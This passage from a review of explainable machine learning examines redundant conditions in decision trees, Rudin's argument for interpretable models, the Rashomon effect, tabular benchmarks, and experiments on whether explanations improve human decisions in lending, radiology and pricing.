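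A simple curve doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what the feature means. For one patient, with a predicted return risk of about 93%, the six top terms were quantities of drugs, including etoposide, mesna and doxorubicin. A cancer doctor would recognise these as signs of aggressive chemotherapy, but the patient might not. Some newer models are even harder to read because each curve is plotted against a weighted mixture of all the features. As Zschech and colleagues note, a curve then no longer corresponds to a single feature. For example, a curve that rises with "0.4 × income − 0.3 × age + 0.2 × history" is hard to interpret, even though it is easy to plot.

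### Needless conditions in trees and rule lists

Listing the conditions on the path to a leaf always gives a sufficient reason for a tree's decision, but often a longer one than necessary. Suppose the lender's tree tests the default record first, then income, then history if the decision is still open. An applicant with a past default, steady income and a long history gets her loan, and the path to her leaf includes all three facts. Steady income and a long history form an abductive explanation without the default, and including it could make her think it helped her.

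Reordering the tests can't remove the problem for this rule. An applicant with three yeses satisfies both of the rule's shortest reasons for approval, but each applicant follows only one path through a tree. The paths therefore can't overlap as the reasons do, so at least one path to approval must contain an extra condition.

A path through a decision tree can contain many more conditions than are needed to guarantee the prediction. If a lender refuses anyone with at least one of ten warning signs, and its tree tests them in turn, an applicant with only the tenth sign gets a path of ten conditions, although the tenth alone guarantees the refusal. A small tree that is provably optimal can have the same fault, because the search minimises the number of leaves, not the length of the reasons. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) examines a tree for tic-tac-toe, adapted from the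 paper by Hu and colleagues, in which one path has five conditions and two of them are enough.

In a rule list, the conditions of the rule that applied may not be sufficient for the prediction, because an earlier rule could have applied if other features had been different. Suppose a loan list begins "if there is no steady income, refuse" and continues "otherwise, if there is no past default, approve". Having no past default doesn't guarantee approval, because the first rule refuses anyone without a steady income. A correct explanation also has to include why the earlier rule didn't apply, but adding a condition for every earlier rule can bring in unnecessary ones. It can also be hard to tell what would reverse a decision. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that deciding whether any change of features could alter a rule list's prediction is NP-complete, like the solver queries about neural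 networks.

They measured the excess by taking the explanation a person would read off the model and using a solver to remove conditions until all that remained were needed. For trees from a commercial program, with a maximum depth of six or eight, an average of about 60% of conditions were unnecessary on the worst dataset. For rule lists from an older program called CN2, the worst average was about 50%, and trees from a third program did worse than either. These are the highest averages for single datasets, so they aren't typical, and on many datasets some explanations had no excess. In a published tree for diagnosing heart disease, they found by hand that at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one path were unnecessary.

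Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that trees and rule lists fail a reasonable test of comprehensibility: a person should be able to find a correct explanation with no unnecessary conditions just by looking at the model. The test is demanding, because a path with extra conditions still correctly describes how the tree reached its decision, and a reader of the four-leaf loan tree can spot the extra condition without help. The measurements are a stronger argument against giving people unshortened paths from larger trees. The solver shortened each explanation in a small fraction of a second, so a lender could easily do this before sending one to an applicant.

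## Does a readable model predict less accurately?

A lender that replaces its black box with a readable model no longer needs post-hoc explanations, but it may lose accuracy. Rudin argues that it usually won't. Her argument has three steps:

1. A post-hoc explanation can't match a black box everywhere, so people can't rely on it.
2. Readable models often predict as well as black boxes when the data have meaningful features, such as income or age.
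3. People who make high-stakes decisions should therefore use readable models instead of explaining black boxes.

### Replies to Rudin

Step 1 holds for a simplified copy of a black box, but an attribution need not imitate the model, and a Shapley value can be exact even for a model nobody can read. Rudin partly concedes this, writing that many methods compute useful "summary statistics of predictions", but she objects to calling these explanations. She also points out how much a summary can omit, using the example of a dog photograph whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. The maps show which pixels mattered but not how the network used them.

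Some of Rudin's objections to black boxes would stand even if the explanations were perfect. COMPAS, the tool for predicting arrests, needs more than 130 facts about each person. If each fact has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this.

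For step 2, Rudin compares COMPAS with a rule list from CORELS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County, Florida, the two have similar rates of true and false positives. This is a good argument against buying COMPAS, but weak evidence about black boxes in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it may not be very accurate. A 2018 contest by the credit-scoring company FICO is a better test. Entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did as well as black boxes, and her team won a prize with an additive model.

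The main obstacle to step 3 is commercial. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if anyone could apply its model by hand, and Rudin sees policy as the only way around this. Making a model readable isn't enough if its owner keeps it secret. According to Rudin, COMPAS's documentation suggests that people could read the model if its owner published it.

Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should be hard to game, because whatever raises it should also make the applicant more creditworthy. This is only partly convincing. A long account history may predict repayment well, but applicants can lengthen theirs by keeping an unused account open, which doesn't make them more likely to repay.

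She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker rule seems easier to defend because it doesn't depend on step 2 being true in general, and each lender would have to check whether it holds for its own task.

### Why a simple model might be just as good

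Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often describe the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as every model *f* in a class *F* whose loss *L* is within a tolerance ε of the best model's:

*R* = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε },

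where *f*\* is the best model. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably contains a readable model.

Noise in the outcomes makes the set larger. Suppose applicants repay exactly when the loan rule would approve them, except that chance reverses some of the outcomes. The loan rule is then the most accurate of the 256 possible rules for the eight combinations of answers.

| Outcomes reversed by chance | Error of the loan rule | Error of "approve if income is steady" | Rules within 5 points of the best |
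|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 12.5% | 1 |
| 30% | 30% | 35% | 9 |
| 40% | 40% | 42.5% | 37 |

A wrong decision about one combination reduces accuracy less when the outcomes for that combination are hard to predict. At 30% noise, three of the nine good rules use fewer features than the loan rule.

The published argument also includes how analysts respond to noise. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), noise makes a model's measured loss vary more between samples. Complex models then do worse on new cases, so the analyst moves to a simpler class of models, where a larger share perform close to the best. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) suggests that this often applies to data about people. For example, whether someone commits a crime within two years of leaving prison depends partly on luck, such as whether they find a job.

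Steps 1 and 2 can both be true for the same reason. A black box's outputs contain no noise, so when a simple model imitates them, every disagreement counts as an error. "Approve if income is steady" gets the loan rule's decision wrong for 12.5% of applicants, but at 30% noise it is only 5 percentage points less accurate than the loan rule at predicting who repays.

The argument has limits. *Amazing Things* notes that Rashomon sets can be extremely small, although most real tabular datasets seem to have large ones. Rudin's later essay *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the effect may be weaker for problems without noise. The simpler model that the theory predicts may also still be too long to read. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) warns that proving that the set contains a readable model is hard in general, and that solving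 for one directly can be harder still. Rudin suggests that if very different algorithms reach similar accuracy on a dataset, its Rashomon set is probably large.

### What the comparisons found

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They searched extensively for good settings and used cross-validation, which tests each model on cases held back from its training, for a total of 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This still allows for readable models to be slightly less accurate on average, or much less accurate on some datasets.

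*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared the explainable boosting machine with LightGBM and XGBoost, two widely used programs that add up the predictions of many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. On 24 real datasets, the average AUC was 0.9094 for LightGBM, 0.9080 for the explainable boosting machine and 0.9079 for XGBoost. LightGBM's lead over the explainable boosting machine means about 14 more correctly ranked pairs in 10,000. The paper's own models, which are more compact, trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points across 40 datasets. Much of the loss in accuracy from making a model readable may therefore come from making it compact.

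*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) found that the explainable boosting machine, a readable model, was significantly more accurate than XGBoost. This fits the argument from noise, since accidents depend heavily on chance.

The gap can also be much larger. In *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026), the explainable boosting machine without pair terms scored below XGBoost on all six datasets, by 0.5 to 7.6 points. Another additive model, NODE-GAM, trailed XGBoost by only about 5 points on the dataset with the largest gap and beat it by 1 point on another.

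#### Larger benchmarks and foundation models

Rudin complains that researchers often choose datasets that favour their own method and tune its rivals badly. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid both problems in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Those they rejected included duplicates, data that didn't start out as tables, and datasets whose outcomes nobody needs to predict. For most models they tried 200 random settings as well as the default, and they chose many of the search ranges with the models' developers.

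TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, in which a lead of 400 points means that a model should win ten comparisons for every one it loses. On one version of the leaderboard, linear models have a rating of 919 and LightGBM has 1,532, so LightGBM should win about 97% of the time. This can be consistent with the tiny differences in AUC for two reasons. Linear models are among the least flexible readable models, and an explainable boosting machine can fit curves that they can't. Elo also counts how often a model wins, not by how much, so a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1.

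The strongest entries are now tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. Given labelled cases from a new table, they predict the remaining cases without further training. Erickson and colleagues found in 2025 that these models excelled mainly on small datasets, but by late 2026 the models led the whole leaderboard. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports a rating of 1,904 for its own model, which ranks fourth, 94 points behind the leader, LimiX-2-1016.

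Even among these models, a big lead in rating can mean a modest difference in error. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a developer's own report, rates its new model at 1,866 and the previous version, TabPFN-3, at 1,631, so the new model should beat the old one about 79% of the time. In the same table, the best method's error is 7% lower than the new model's and 11% lower than the old model's, averaged over the datasets. With an 11% difference, if the old model's error on a dataset were 0.100, the best method's would be 0.089.

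The ratings are closer on BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets that also tests models on later time periods and on groups missing from the training data. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives ratings for the benchmark's 98 classification datasets. Linear models are rated 949, CatBoost (another program that adds up trees) 1,169, and the foundation model TabICLv2 1,176. CatBoost should therefore beat a linear model 78% of the time. The two benchmarks differ in several ways, including which models compete, so the closer ratings don't prove that changing conditions favour simple models.

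To make foundation models easier to inspect, *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) changes the last layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data. On 55 datasets, the modified version did about as well as existing foundation models. A lender could see which past borrowers counted most towards a prediction, but not why the network treats them as similar to the applicant, because the earlier layers remain a black box.

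#### Where the gap is small and where it is large

The accuracy gap tends to be small when the features are meaningful, the outcomes are noisy, and features interact mostly in pairs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy when interactions among many features dominate. An example is a lamp that is on when an odd number of its three switches are up. Knowing the positions of any two switches gives no information about the lamp, so an additive model with pair terms can do no better than always predicting a 50% chance that it is on. A decision tree gets every case right with eight leaves, which people can still read, but it would need 1,024 leaves for ten switches.

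Rudin agrees that the choice of algorithm greatly affects accuracy for images and sound. She still thinks researchers can build readable networks for these.

Fixed benchmarks may also undervalue readable models. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models, which exposed data errors they could then correct. That is one team's experience, but the pneumonia model gives some support, since its heart-rate curve revealed that the data recorded normal rates as zero.

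### Equally accurate models, different reasons

The Rashomon effect makes it easier to find a readable model, but it also makes every explanation less informative about the world. Three of the rules that came within 5 points of the best at 30% noise have exactly the same error, 35%, and all three approve the applicant who has three yeses.

| Rule | Shapley values (income, default record, history) | Abductive explanation |
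|---|---|---|
| steady income | 0.5, 0, 0 | {income} |
| steady income and no past default | 0.375, 0.375, 0 | {income, default record} |
| steady income and long history | 0.375, 0, 0.375 | {income, history} |

Each explanation is faithful to its own rule, and the rules are all easy to read. But when an applicant is told that her clean record helped her get the loan, she learns which rule the lender chose, not whether clean records matter for repayment. Monotonicity constraints don't settle that question either, because all three rules satisfy them for every feature.

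A lender with little data might not notice that the full loan rule is better. The full rule disagrees with each of the three simpler rules about only one applicant in eight, so only about six of 50 past borrowers would help distinguish it from any given simpler rule.

The lender's choice of rule can also change who gets a loan. An applicant with steady income, a clean record and a short history gets a loan under the first two rules in the table but not under the third. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) studies how developers' choices lead to such arbitrary differences.

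Rudin considers it an advantage to have many good models, because an expert can choose the most readable one or add constraints without losing accuracy. This is true for an expert who knows something the data don't show, as the doctors did about asthma. But a lender could use the same freedom to pick whichever model gives the most respectable reasons.

Looking at many good models instead of one is a partial remedy. Researchers have developed ways to compute or visualise the Rashomon set for some kinds of model, and an analyst can then report how much a feature's importance varies across the set. For the applicant with three yeses, income's Shapley value ranges from 0.375 to 0.5 across the loan rule and the three simpler ones, while the default record's ranges from 0 to 0.375. Income therefore matters under all four rules, but whether the default record matters depends on the rule.

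## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

In experiments so far, explanations have on average improved people's decisions very little. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles in which people classified cases with or without a model's help. People who got advice with an explanation did much better than people who got no advice, but only slightly better than people who got advice without an explanation.

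### Four outcomes and the right comparison

An explanation could change how well a loan officer predicts the model's decisions, how many of its errors she notices, how often her own final decision is right, and how much she trusts the model. These don't necessarily improve together. An officer who knows the model's rule can predict every decision it will make without knowing which approved applicants will fail to repay. An officer who trusts the model completely notices none of its errors, yet her decisions still improve if the model is right more often than she is.

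To measure how explanations affect final decisions, a study also needs a comparison group that gets the same advice without explanations. Suppose officers working alone are correct for 65% of applicants, the model is correct for 80%, and officers who see the model's advice with its SHAP values are correct for 76%. The officers' gain of 11 points could come entirely from the advice, because officers who saw the same advice without SHAP values might also have reached 76%.

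The two groups should also consist of different people. Someone who has already judged twenty applicants without explanations has had practice by the time the explanations appear. Haag therefore left out studies in which the same people tried several kinds of support.

### The pooled results

Haag scored people by the share of their decisions that were correct. A gain of two percentage points means more in a task where everyone scores about the same than in one where scores vary widely, so the meta-analysis divides each gain by the spread of the scores. The resulting unit is Hedges' *g*:

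*g* = *J* × (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of the scores.

The factor *J* is slightly below 1 and corrects a tendency to overestimate effects in small samples. It is about 0.96 for a study with 20 participants and almost exactly 1 for a study with 200. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a *g* of 0.52 is a gain of 5.2 points and a *g* of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points.

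| Comparison | Pooled effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| explained advice against unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| – counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

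These numbers mean that, if scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explained advice outscores a randomly chosen person with no advice about 64% of the time, but outscores one with unexplained advice only about 52.5% of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which is higher if, for example, the researchers don't describe how they assigned people to groups or drop participants afterwards. The benefit of explanations over plain advice was 0.05 in the studies at low risk, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Leaving out the four high-risk studies lowers the pooled effect to 0.07, and its confidence interval then includes zero. Haag was also fairly lenient, rating studies as low risk if their only fault was having no published analysis plan.

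The differences between the three types of explanation are well within what chance would produce, so the meta-analysis doesn't show that feature attributions work better than the other two. Only the interval for feature attributions excludes zero, because that estimate is more precise. Inherently interpretable models have no row in the table because most of the studies used post-hoc explanations, so the meta-analysis can't test whether these models, which Rudin prefers, help the people who use them.

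Explanations seem to have made little difference in most of the studies and a lot in a few, although an average near zero could also have come from large benefits in some tasks and large harms in others. Sampling error could explain only about half of the variation between the results. Most of the rest came from five unusual results, and without them the average was still only 0.10. An earlier and smaller analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found no effect of explanations compared with the model's predictions alone.

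The analysis covers only classification accuracy. It leaves out how long people took, whether they learned anything for later cases, and how well they could predict the model's output.

### Following more advice without deciding better

A single experiment can easily miss an effect as small as 0.09. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold, researchers would need about 1,900 people in each group, and few experiments have nearly that many. Null results from smaller experiments are therefore compatible with a tiny benefit, but these experiments often show how people used the advice.

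Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, asked 288 people, most with little experience of lending, to approve or reject eight loan requests each. Some had no AI advice, some had advice alone, and the rest had advice explained by similar cases, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the six groups. An exploratory analysis suggested that counterfactuals improved accuracy, although participants found them harder to understand than attributions. The possible accuracy gain needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, since Haag's pooled estimate for counterfactuals is about zero.

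The model's stated confidence had a much clearer effect. When confidence was high, people followed the model's advice more often and reported less mental effort. They had reason to be careful, because the interface showed the model's accuracy as 83%, but the model was right about only 63% of the requests they saw.

Language models can now write a fluent justification for any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether these justifications help people make better decisions. They had GPT-4o predict whether people earned above a certain income and whether students would pass a course. Three groups saw each prediction with an explanation by GPT-4o, which was neutral for one group, somewhat persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third. A fourth group saw only the predictions. The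 320 participants each judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly, although people followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. An exploratory analysis suggests that this didn't improve accuracy because their agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as their agreement with correct ones, which cancelled the gain.

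People followed the extremely persuasive explanations no more than the neutral ones and took longer to decide, so the persuasion seems to have been excessive. GPT-4o was already out of date when the experiment ended. Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and expected similar results, but they did not test the newer explanations on people.

Explanations can also improve understanding without affecting decisions. Marusich and colleagues cite work by Martens and colleagues, who turned SHAP values into short stories. People who read the stories understood the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw SHAP values, but were no more likely to make the same decisions as the model.

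### Showing people the whole model

Unlike those experiments, which explained single predictions, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of showing people a complete readable model. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. Some saw its coefficients, while others saw it as a black box. Depending on the participant, the formula used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The two formulas gave the same rounded predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model looked.

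In the first experiment, each participant practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula with its coefficients guessed its predictions best, while those who saw all eight coefficients did worse than even the people who saw none.

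People understood the small model better, but their estimates were no closer to its predictions than those of people with the eight-feature black box. For ordinary apartments, people with a model were more accurate than people without one, but they would have been more accurate still if they had copied the model's answer. People in this experiment also said they had more confidence in the small model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, even though they didn't follow it more closely. Asking people how much they trust a model is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how they use its advice.

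#### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two-feature formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so the bathrooms added $1,050,000 to the predicted price, while the 726 square feet of floor area added only $726,000. Anyone who looked at the coefficients could have noticed that this was absurd. But people who could see the coefficients corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

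The researchers considered two possible reasons. People who could see the coefficients had just guessed the model's high prediction fairly accurately, and that guess may have raised their own estimates. They may also have been too focused on the numbers to notice the odd layout.

The third experiment changed the procedure. People estimated all the prices before they heard anything about a model, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured how far they moved:

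weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first estimates $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and revises their estimate to $1.1 million has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, so they gave the advice a weight of 0.25. The average weight was about the same for the small readable model and the large black box, and calling the black box a "human expert" made no significant difference. This time, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's mistakes as well as everyone else did.

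In the fourth experiment, participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction first, so that guess could no longer influence their estimates. People who saw the coefficients still corrected the model's errors less than people who didn't. But when a message in red pointed out that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, everyone's estimates improved and the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. This fits the idea that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment's details.

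These results come from people with no special training using a single linear formula on a few unusual apartments, so they don't show that readable models are harmful in lending. A lender could still copy the remedy and warn its officers when an applicant is unlike those in the training data. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest asking people for their own estimate first and hiding the model's details until someone requests them.

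The coefficients did help the researchers, who saw from the formula that it would overvalue bathrooms and designed the three-bathroom apartment around that fault. Similarly, the doctors in the pneumonia project found the asthma error by studying the model before anyone used it on patients. A readable model may help people much more when they have time to check it for faults than when they are using it to decide a case.

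### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

The most encouraging results come from people doing something close to their usual work. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes one experiment with 48 workers at a Siemens factory and another with 113 American radiologists. The workers looked for defects in 200 pictures of circuit boards, and the radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All participants saw a score from 0 to 100 for each picture. The comparison group saw only this score, while the others also saw a heatmap of the areas that influenced it.

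About 14% of the pictures in each experiment showed a defect or a lesion, so a person who passed every picture would be right 86% of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty cases people caught and the share of sound cases they passed. A person who passed every picture would score only 50% on this measure.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
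|---|---|---|---|---|
| balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In Haag's unit, the gains in balanced accuracy are roughly 1.0 for the workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, assuming the groups in each experiment were about the same size. Both are far above the average of 0.09. People with heatmaps took no longer to decide and slightly outperformed the AI alone, whose balanced accuracy was 95.6% for the circuit boards and 82.2% for the X-rays.

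The last row of the table shows that the factory workers caught more of the AI's errors when they had heatmaps, but the radiologists caught fewer. Judging from its reported accuracy, the AI was wrong about only five pictures in each experiment. On average, radiologists with heatmaps followed about 4 more of the AI's correct scores than radiologists without them, and about 0.3 more of its wrong scores. That is a net benefit when the AI is right about 45 of the 50 pictures. With a less accurate AI, the same tendency to agree could make decisions worse.

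The radiologists' gain also came entirely from fewer false alarms, because both groups found the same share of lesions. That share was well above the AI's 71.4%, so a radiologist who simply followed the AI would have missed more lesions.

Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points over AI advice without explanations. Its participants had also seen an AI with a systematic bias, and Senoner and colleagues suggest this may have lowered their trust and so reduced the benefit. People often don't know whether a model is biased, so the smaller figure may be more realistic for some workplaces.

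### When is it worth checking the advice?

Why would heatmaps reduce overreliance among factory workers but not among radiologists? One plausible reason is the cost of checking. A person who gets advice can follow it, check it, or ignore it and solve the task alone. If she thinks the advice is wrong with probability *p*, and a mistake would cost her *L*, then a check that always exposes a mistake is worth making when its cost *c* satisfies

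*c* < *p* × *L*.

Suppose the score is wrong for one circuit board in twenty, and a mistake is as bad as losing 100 seconds of work. Checking the score is then worthwhile only if it takes no more than five seconds. If comparing the whole board with a picture of a faultless one takes 20 seconds, the worker does better to accept the score without checking. A heatmap that marks one suspicious spot might cut the comparison to two seconds, which would make checking worthwhile.

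The Siemens workers could compare each board with a picture of a faultless one, while the radiologists had no such reference for a particular patient's healthy chest. A heatmap could direct them to a shadow, but they still had to decide whether it was a lesion, which is the hard part of the task. An explanation is therefore most likely to reduce overreliance when checking it takes much less effort than solving the task from scratch.

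Many explanations don't offer such a shortcut. If a loan officer learns that income contributed 0.458 to an applicant's score, she knows something about the model, but she can't use it to check whether the applicant will repay. She would still have to assess the whole application. If the explanation also makes the model seem more reliable, she will underestimate *p* and check even less. This would account for the people in the language-model experiment who followed more wrong predictions after reading a sensible-sounding justification.

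These results fit the account but don't prove it. The experiments with factory workers and radiologists differed in many other ways, including task difficulty and AI accuracy, and neither deliberately varied the effort needed to check the AI. An easy check can also fail, because a worker who looks only at the highlighted spot will miss a defect that the heatmap doesn't mark.

### Deciding when to hand over the task

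Explanations can also help by showing people the limits of their own judgement. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German estate agents each had to predict the listing prices of four apartments. They could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI, without seeing what the AI would predict. Before they started, some agents saw SHAP plots of how each feature affected the AI's predictions in general, but they got no explanations for the apartments they had to price.

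A prediction counted as correct if it came within 10% of the listing price. Agents who saw no plots expected to be right 54% of the time and were right 11% of the time. Agents who saw the plots expected to be right 44% of the time and were right 14% of the time. The improvement in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the drop in confidence was clear. Agents who saw the plots were still badly overconfident, though less so than those who didn't.

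They also delegated more of the apartments (54% instead of 41%), and the average error fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. Any increase in delegation would have reduced the error somewhat, because the AI was much more accurate than the agents, but delegating more apartments at random would have reduced it only to about €290,000. Most of the gain came from a better choice of which apartments to delegate, which left the agents with ones they could price more accurately.

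The researchers tested whether the plots had taught the agents to price apartments by having them decide about one apartment before seeing its details. The plots did not improve these predictions, which suggests that the agents had learned when to doubt themselves rather than how to price apartments.

In a second experiment, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay peer-to-peer loans. Across the two experiments, the benefit appeared mainly when explanations showed people that the AI's reasoning differed from their own. A loan officer who learns that the model gives a lot of weight to a factor she has always ignored may start to question her own assessments.

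But that discovery helps only if the model's unusual reasoning is correct. If the reasoning came from an error like the one about asthma, an officer who lost confidence in herself would delegate exactly the cases where she knew better. In the estate agents' experiment, delegating every apartment to the AI would have cut the average error to about €114,000, much lower than the agents achieved with any amount of explanation.

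### How many explanation methods have people tested?

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched Scopus, a large research database, for every paper on explainable AI and found 18,254. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation on people in some form.

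The true share is probably higher, because a paper can report a user study without using one of those phrases in its abstract. Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had tested its method with users. Not every paper on explainable AI needs such a test. The correctness of a proof about Shapley values, for example, doesn't depend on what users do with it. But even one in five is low for a field whose methods are supposed to help people understand something.

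The 128 papers also varied a lot in quality. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many used students to test explanations designed for doctors, pilots or security analysts. Researchers often asked participants only whether they found the method explainable, or whether they preferred it to an obviously worse alternative. A participant can answer yes to both questions and still follow the model when its prediction is wrong.

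## Do explanations help the people a decision is about?

A refused applicant, unlike a loan officer, can't overrule the model. She wants to know whether the lender made a mistake and what would have to change for her to get the loan. If the loan rule refuses an applicant with steady income, a past default and a short account history, she learns something different from each type of explanation.

| Explanation | What she learns |
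|---|---|
| Shapley values | income 0.208, default record −0.292, history −0.292 |
| abductive explanation | a past default and a short history guarantee refusal, whatever the income |
| points total | she has 2 points and needs 3; a clean record or a long history would add 1 |
| counterfactual | she would get the loan with a clean record, or with a long history |

She might conclude from the Shapley values that fixing one of the two problems would take her halfway to approval, when it would get her the loan. A stricter lender might approve only applicants with all three advantages. Her Shapley values would then be 0.042, −0.083 and −0.083. The signs are the same as before and the two negative values are still equal, but she would have to fix both problems to get a loan from this lender.

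The abductive explanation correctly shows her that her income can't change the refusal, but it can still mislead her about what would be enough for approval. At the stricter lender, either a past default or a short history is enough on its own to guarantee refusal. If she hears only about the default, she may deal with that, apply again, and be refused because of her short history.

The points total avoids both misunderstandings because she can see how far short she fell and how many points each answer is worth. However, the lender can offer this explanation only if it uses a scoring system. A counterfactual works for any model and answers her second question directly.

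It is harder for the applicant to establish whether the lender made a mistake, partly because there are several kinds of mistake. If the lender has put someone else's default on her record, she can spot the error as soon as an explanation mentions a default. If the facts are right but the rule is unreasonable, she needs to see more of the rule. If the lender wrongly rejected her because it predicted she wouldn't repay the loan, no explanation of the model can show that she would have.

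### When the smallest change is bad advice

A counterfactual for a refused applicant *x* is the input *x*′ that

minimises *d*(*x*, *x*′) among all inputs with *f*(*x*′) = 1,

where *d* measures the distance between two inputs. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, credit Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell with bringing such explanations into explainable AI.

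The advice depends on how someone chooses to measure distance. Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of euros to her years of account history, and approves totals of 40 or more. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has four years of history is six short. She could qualify by earning €6,000 more or by waiting six years. A program that measures distance in plain euros and years compares 6,000 with 6 and recommends waiting. If it first divides each change by the feature's typical spread, say €10,000 and three years, it compares 0.6 with 2 and recommends the raise.

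The nearest approved input may also be out of her reach. The applicant with the past default can't undo it, and building a long history takes years, during which the lender may replace the model. Programs can leave out changes that the developer marks as impossible, or offer several options to choose from. DiCE, one of the methods that State and colleagues describe, returns several different counterfactuals. Another, LORE, gives one rule for the actual decision and one for the opposite decision.

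But a counterfactual that leaves out impossible changes is less useful for finding mistakes. If the program omits the default because she can't undo it, she learns that a longer history would have helped, but not that the lender has a default on file. To contest a refusal, an applicant needs to know which facts counted against her, including those she can't change.

An applicant can also make a change that gets her approved without making her more likely to repay, such as keeping an unused account open to lengthen her credit history. If she does this because of a counterfactual and then defaults on the loan, the explanation has harmed both her and the lender. A counterfactual is good financial advice only if the feature affects repayment, and the model's predictions can't establish that.

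Few researchers have tested how people use counterfactual explanations. State and colleagues cite a 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues, which found that only 21% of counterfactual methods had been tested on people.

### What EU data protection law requires

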